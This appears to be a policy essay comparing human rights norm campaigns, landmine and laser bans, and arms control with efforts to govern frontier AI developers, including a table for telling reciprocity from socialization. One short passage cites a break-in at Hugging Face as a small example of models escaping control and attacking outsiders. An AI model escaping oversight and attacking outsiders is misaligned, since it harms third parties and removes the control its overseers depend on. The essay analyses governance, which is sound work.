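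However, the human rights norm was less settled in 1973 than it now appears. In *Human Rights Futures*, Hopgood, Snyder and Vinjamuri point to historians who reject the idea of steady progress from the 1940s and date the movement's real rise to the 1970s. The outcry over Chile helped bring about the UN convention against torture, adopted 11 years after the coup, so campaigners built part of the norm while they were using it.

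Companies also conceded before governments had agreed what to ask of them, so pressure can evidently work without full agreement on a norm. Shell and Nike changed their policies in 1997 and 1998. In 2004 the UN Commission on Human Rights said that a draft text on companies' duties had no legal standing, and the UN did not endorse guiding principles for business until 2011.

Nike's critics and managers could agree that children should not be stitching footballs, and they argued mainly about who was responsible. AI developers and their critics agree that nobody should help a terrorist build a biological weapon, but they disagree about how likely a given model is to do so and how much testing is enough. A developer can therefore accept the norm and still sincerely think a demand goes too far, which makes shaming less effective. Better evidence about the danger would help more than another declaration.

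Documents may spread without a core group of states. *The Missing Norm Champions* (2026) reports that more than 60 countries, including over two dozen developing countries, have published national AI policies since 2016 without a push from international organizations. This only weakly answers the objection, because a national AI policy may mostly be a plan for economic growth.

### Years against months

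Chile took more than 16 years to go from the coup to an elected government. The landmine campaign won a treaty in five years, which is fast for diplomacy. In the scenario Gan uses, AI models take 18 months to go from automating the work of machine learning engineers to surpassing human experts in every scientific field. If AI advances at anything like that pace, even a campaign as quick as the one against landmines would finish too late.

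Slow procedures make the problem worse. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, and by 2024 they had produced little beyond 11 guiding principles. SIPRI reports that critics blame the consensus rule, which has allowed some participants to block progress. Under a similar rule, either the United States or China could stop an agreement on frontier AI.

Some AI norms have moved faster than this. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 became a legal duty in California within 20 months. Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, notes that the Trump administration came to office promising to cut back AI oversight but issued the June 2026 order on frontier models within a year and a half. However, governments can write rules much faster than they can change practices inside companies.

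Arms control is also slow. The START negotiations opened in 1982 and took nine years. The speed of AI is therefore a reason to agree on general duties early, but not a reason to prefer a treaty over social pressure. A duty to test models before release can stay the same while the tests change every few months, but a treaty that specifies one test or computing threshold may be out of date before it takes effect.

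The objection is strongest against the spiral's final phase, in which compliance becomes a habit. Habits form through repetition in fairly stable conditions. A company whose models, staff and security problems change every few months has to keep working out what compliance means, so its good conduct will depend on outside monitoring for longer.

### Harm that has not happened

Survivors of torture can campaign against it, whereas campaigners against AI catastrophe are trying to prevent something that has not yet happened. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* observes that some of the movement's concerns may only prove right in the future, so researchers cannot yet study them. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* adds that rules against future risks are politically difficult because companies bear the costs immediately, while hardly anyone benefits in the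 near term. It also argues that some safety advocates lost credibility by stressing biological risks before there was good evidence of them.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have a similar problem. Rosert and Sauer point out that these campaigners have no gruesome photographs or characteristic injury to show. Engineers can add autonomous functions to almost any weapon, and an autonomous drone may look exactly like one with a human pilot. The campaign's phrase "killer robots" attracts attention but makes the danger sound like science fiction. A "dangerous" AI model is just as hard to picture, and it may have the same weights as a product that millions of people find useful.

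Governments have occasionally acted before there were victims. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1986, and states adopted one in October 1995, before any army had brought such weapons into regular use. The Red Cross had persuaded them largely through meetings of experts, with little public campaigning. It could describe an injury that everyone understood and feared, and a pamphlet compared the lasers to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. Armies also gave up little, because they could still use lasers for aiming and measuring distance. Expert persuasion might also work for a narrow rule on AI, such as a ban on giving models control of nuclear weapons, but it is much less likely to work for a rule that would delay profitable models.

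Incidents also create victims and witnesses. Hugging Face was the victim of a break-in that METR documented, bereaved parents have sued developers, and employees have resigned and described what worried them. These cases give campaigners concrete examples, but the complaints are often about harms other than extinction. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, by an organiser of the campaign group PauseAI, estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances.

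A landmine survivor had suffered exactly the harm that the treaty was meant to prevent. A parent whose child came to depend on a chatbot has a strong reason to demand age limits, but no particular reason to care about tests for weapons risks. Campaigners who rely on present victims may therefore win good laws that do little to prevent catastrophe. The July break-in is more useful to them because it was a small example of what they fear, which is models escaping control and attacking outsiders.

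### Older criticisms of the spiral

Some doubts about the model have nothing to do with technology. Hafner-Burton and Ron (2009), in *Seeing Double*, found that scholars who studied individual countries were mostly optimistic about human rights campaigns, while those who compared many countries statistically were sceptical. Between 1981 and 2000, press coverage of human rights increased, as did the number of international organizations that deal with them and of trade agreements that mention them. But the two standard measures of killing, torture and political imprisonment showed little change in most regions.

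Part of the disagreement came from the choice of cases. Many early studies covered Latin America, where churches, local activists and members of the US Congress all supported reform. Repression there fell by one of the two measures and rose by the other, so it is uncertain whether reform succeeded even in these cases. Research on AI developers could repeat the mistake in choosing cases by concentrating on Anthropic, which publishes more than its competitors and gives outsiders access.

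Hafner-Burton and Ron also explain why promises are easier to get than results. Persuading elites to talk about rights involves tens of thousands of people, but changing what happens in prisons and police stations involves tens of millions. This part of their criticism applies less to frontier AI because a few companies train the leading models.

Hopgood and colleagues describe a different problem, backlash. People whose power a norm threatens may reject it openly, ignore it, or use its language for their own ends, as when a government restricts speech in the name of the "rights of the community". Frontier AI has versions of all three. The industry funded campaigns against legislators who wanted stricter rules, some signatories of the Seoul commitments published nothing, and a developer could use safety as an argument for rules that only large companies can afford.

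The scope conditions help explain the statistical finding that conduct improves after a signature in some countries but not in others. They also discourage the assumption that every state will reach the fifth phase. But they address only how likely an actor is to comply with a norm that stays in place. None of them covers a norm that is losing support, or measures how well organised its opponents are. Because the 2013 book does not weight the conditions, a scholar can explain almost any result afterwards by stressing whichever condition fits, and the best protection against this is to make predictions in advance.

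### Telling the two explanations apart

Arms control and socialization lead to different expectations about AI, though the table simplifies both.

| What to watch | If reciprocity explains restraint | If socialization explains it |
|---|---|---|
| One power breaks an agreement | The other soon stops complying | Some developers and agencies keep to the rule anyway |
| What promises cover | Things that inspectors can count, such as chips | Also conduct that outsiders cannot easily check |
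| Who changes first | Both rivals, at about the same time | Those with the most active critics |
| Countries outside the race | Little change unless a great power pays or presses them | They adopt the norm to keep their standing |

A breakdown in the talks between Washington and Beijing would provide the best evidence on whether reciprocity or socialization explains developers' restraint. Reciprocity would be the better explanation if American and Chinese developers both then cut back their testing, and socialization would be the better one if only those facing strong criticism at home kept testing. The continued safety work of Chinese companies under American chip controls slightly favours socialization, but that work has required little sacrifice so far, so either theory could explain it.

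A change of leader is a less obvious test. In a later book, Vaynman finds that political uncertainty, caused for example by a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control between enemies possible. Rivals that expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive inspections, while those that had relied on informal understandings may prefer a lightly monitored one. Socialization would instead require that the new leader, or people the leader listens to, accept the norm. If the next American president showed no interest in AI safety but still signed an agreement with China that included intensive inspections, Vaynman's explanation would fit better than socialization.

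Commercial interest is a third possibility, and may partly explain why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But if a company reported a serious incident that nobody else could have discovered, and lost sales as a result, neither commercial interest nor arms control would easily explain its decision.
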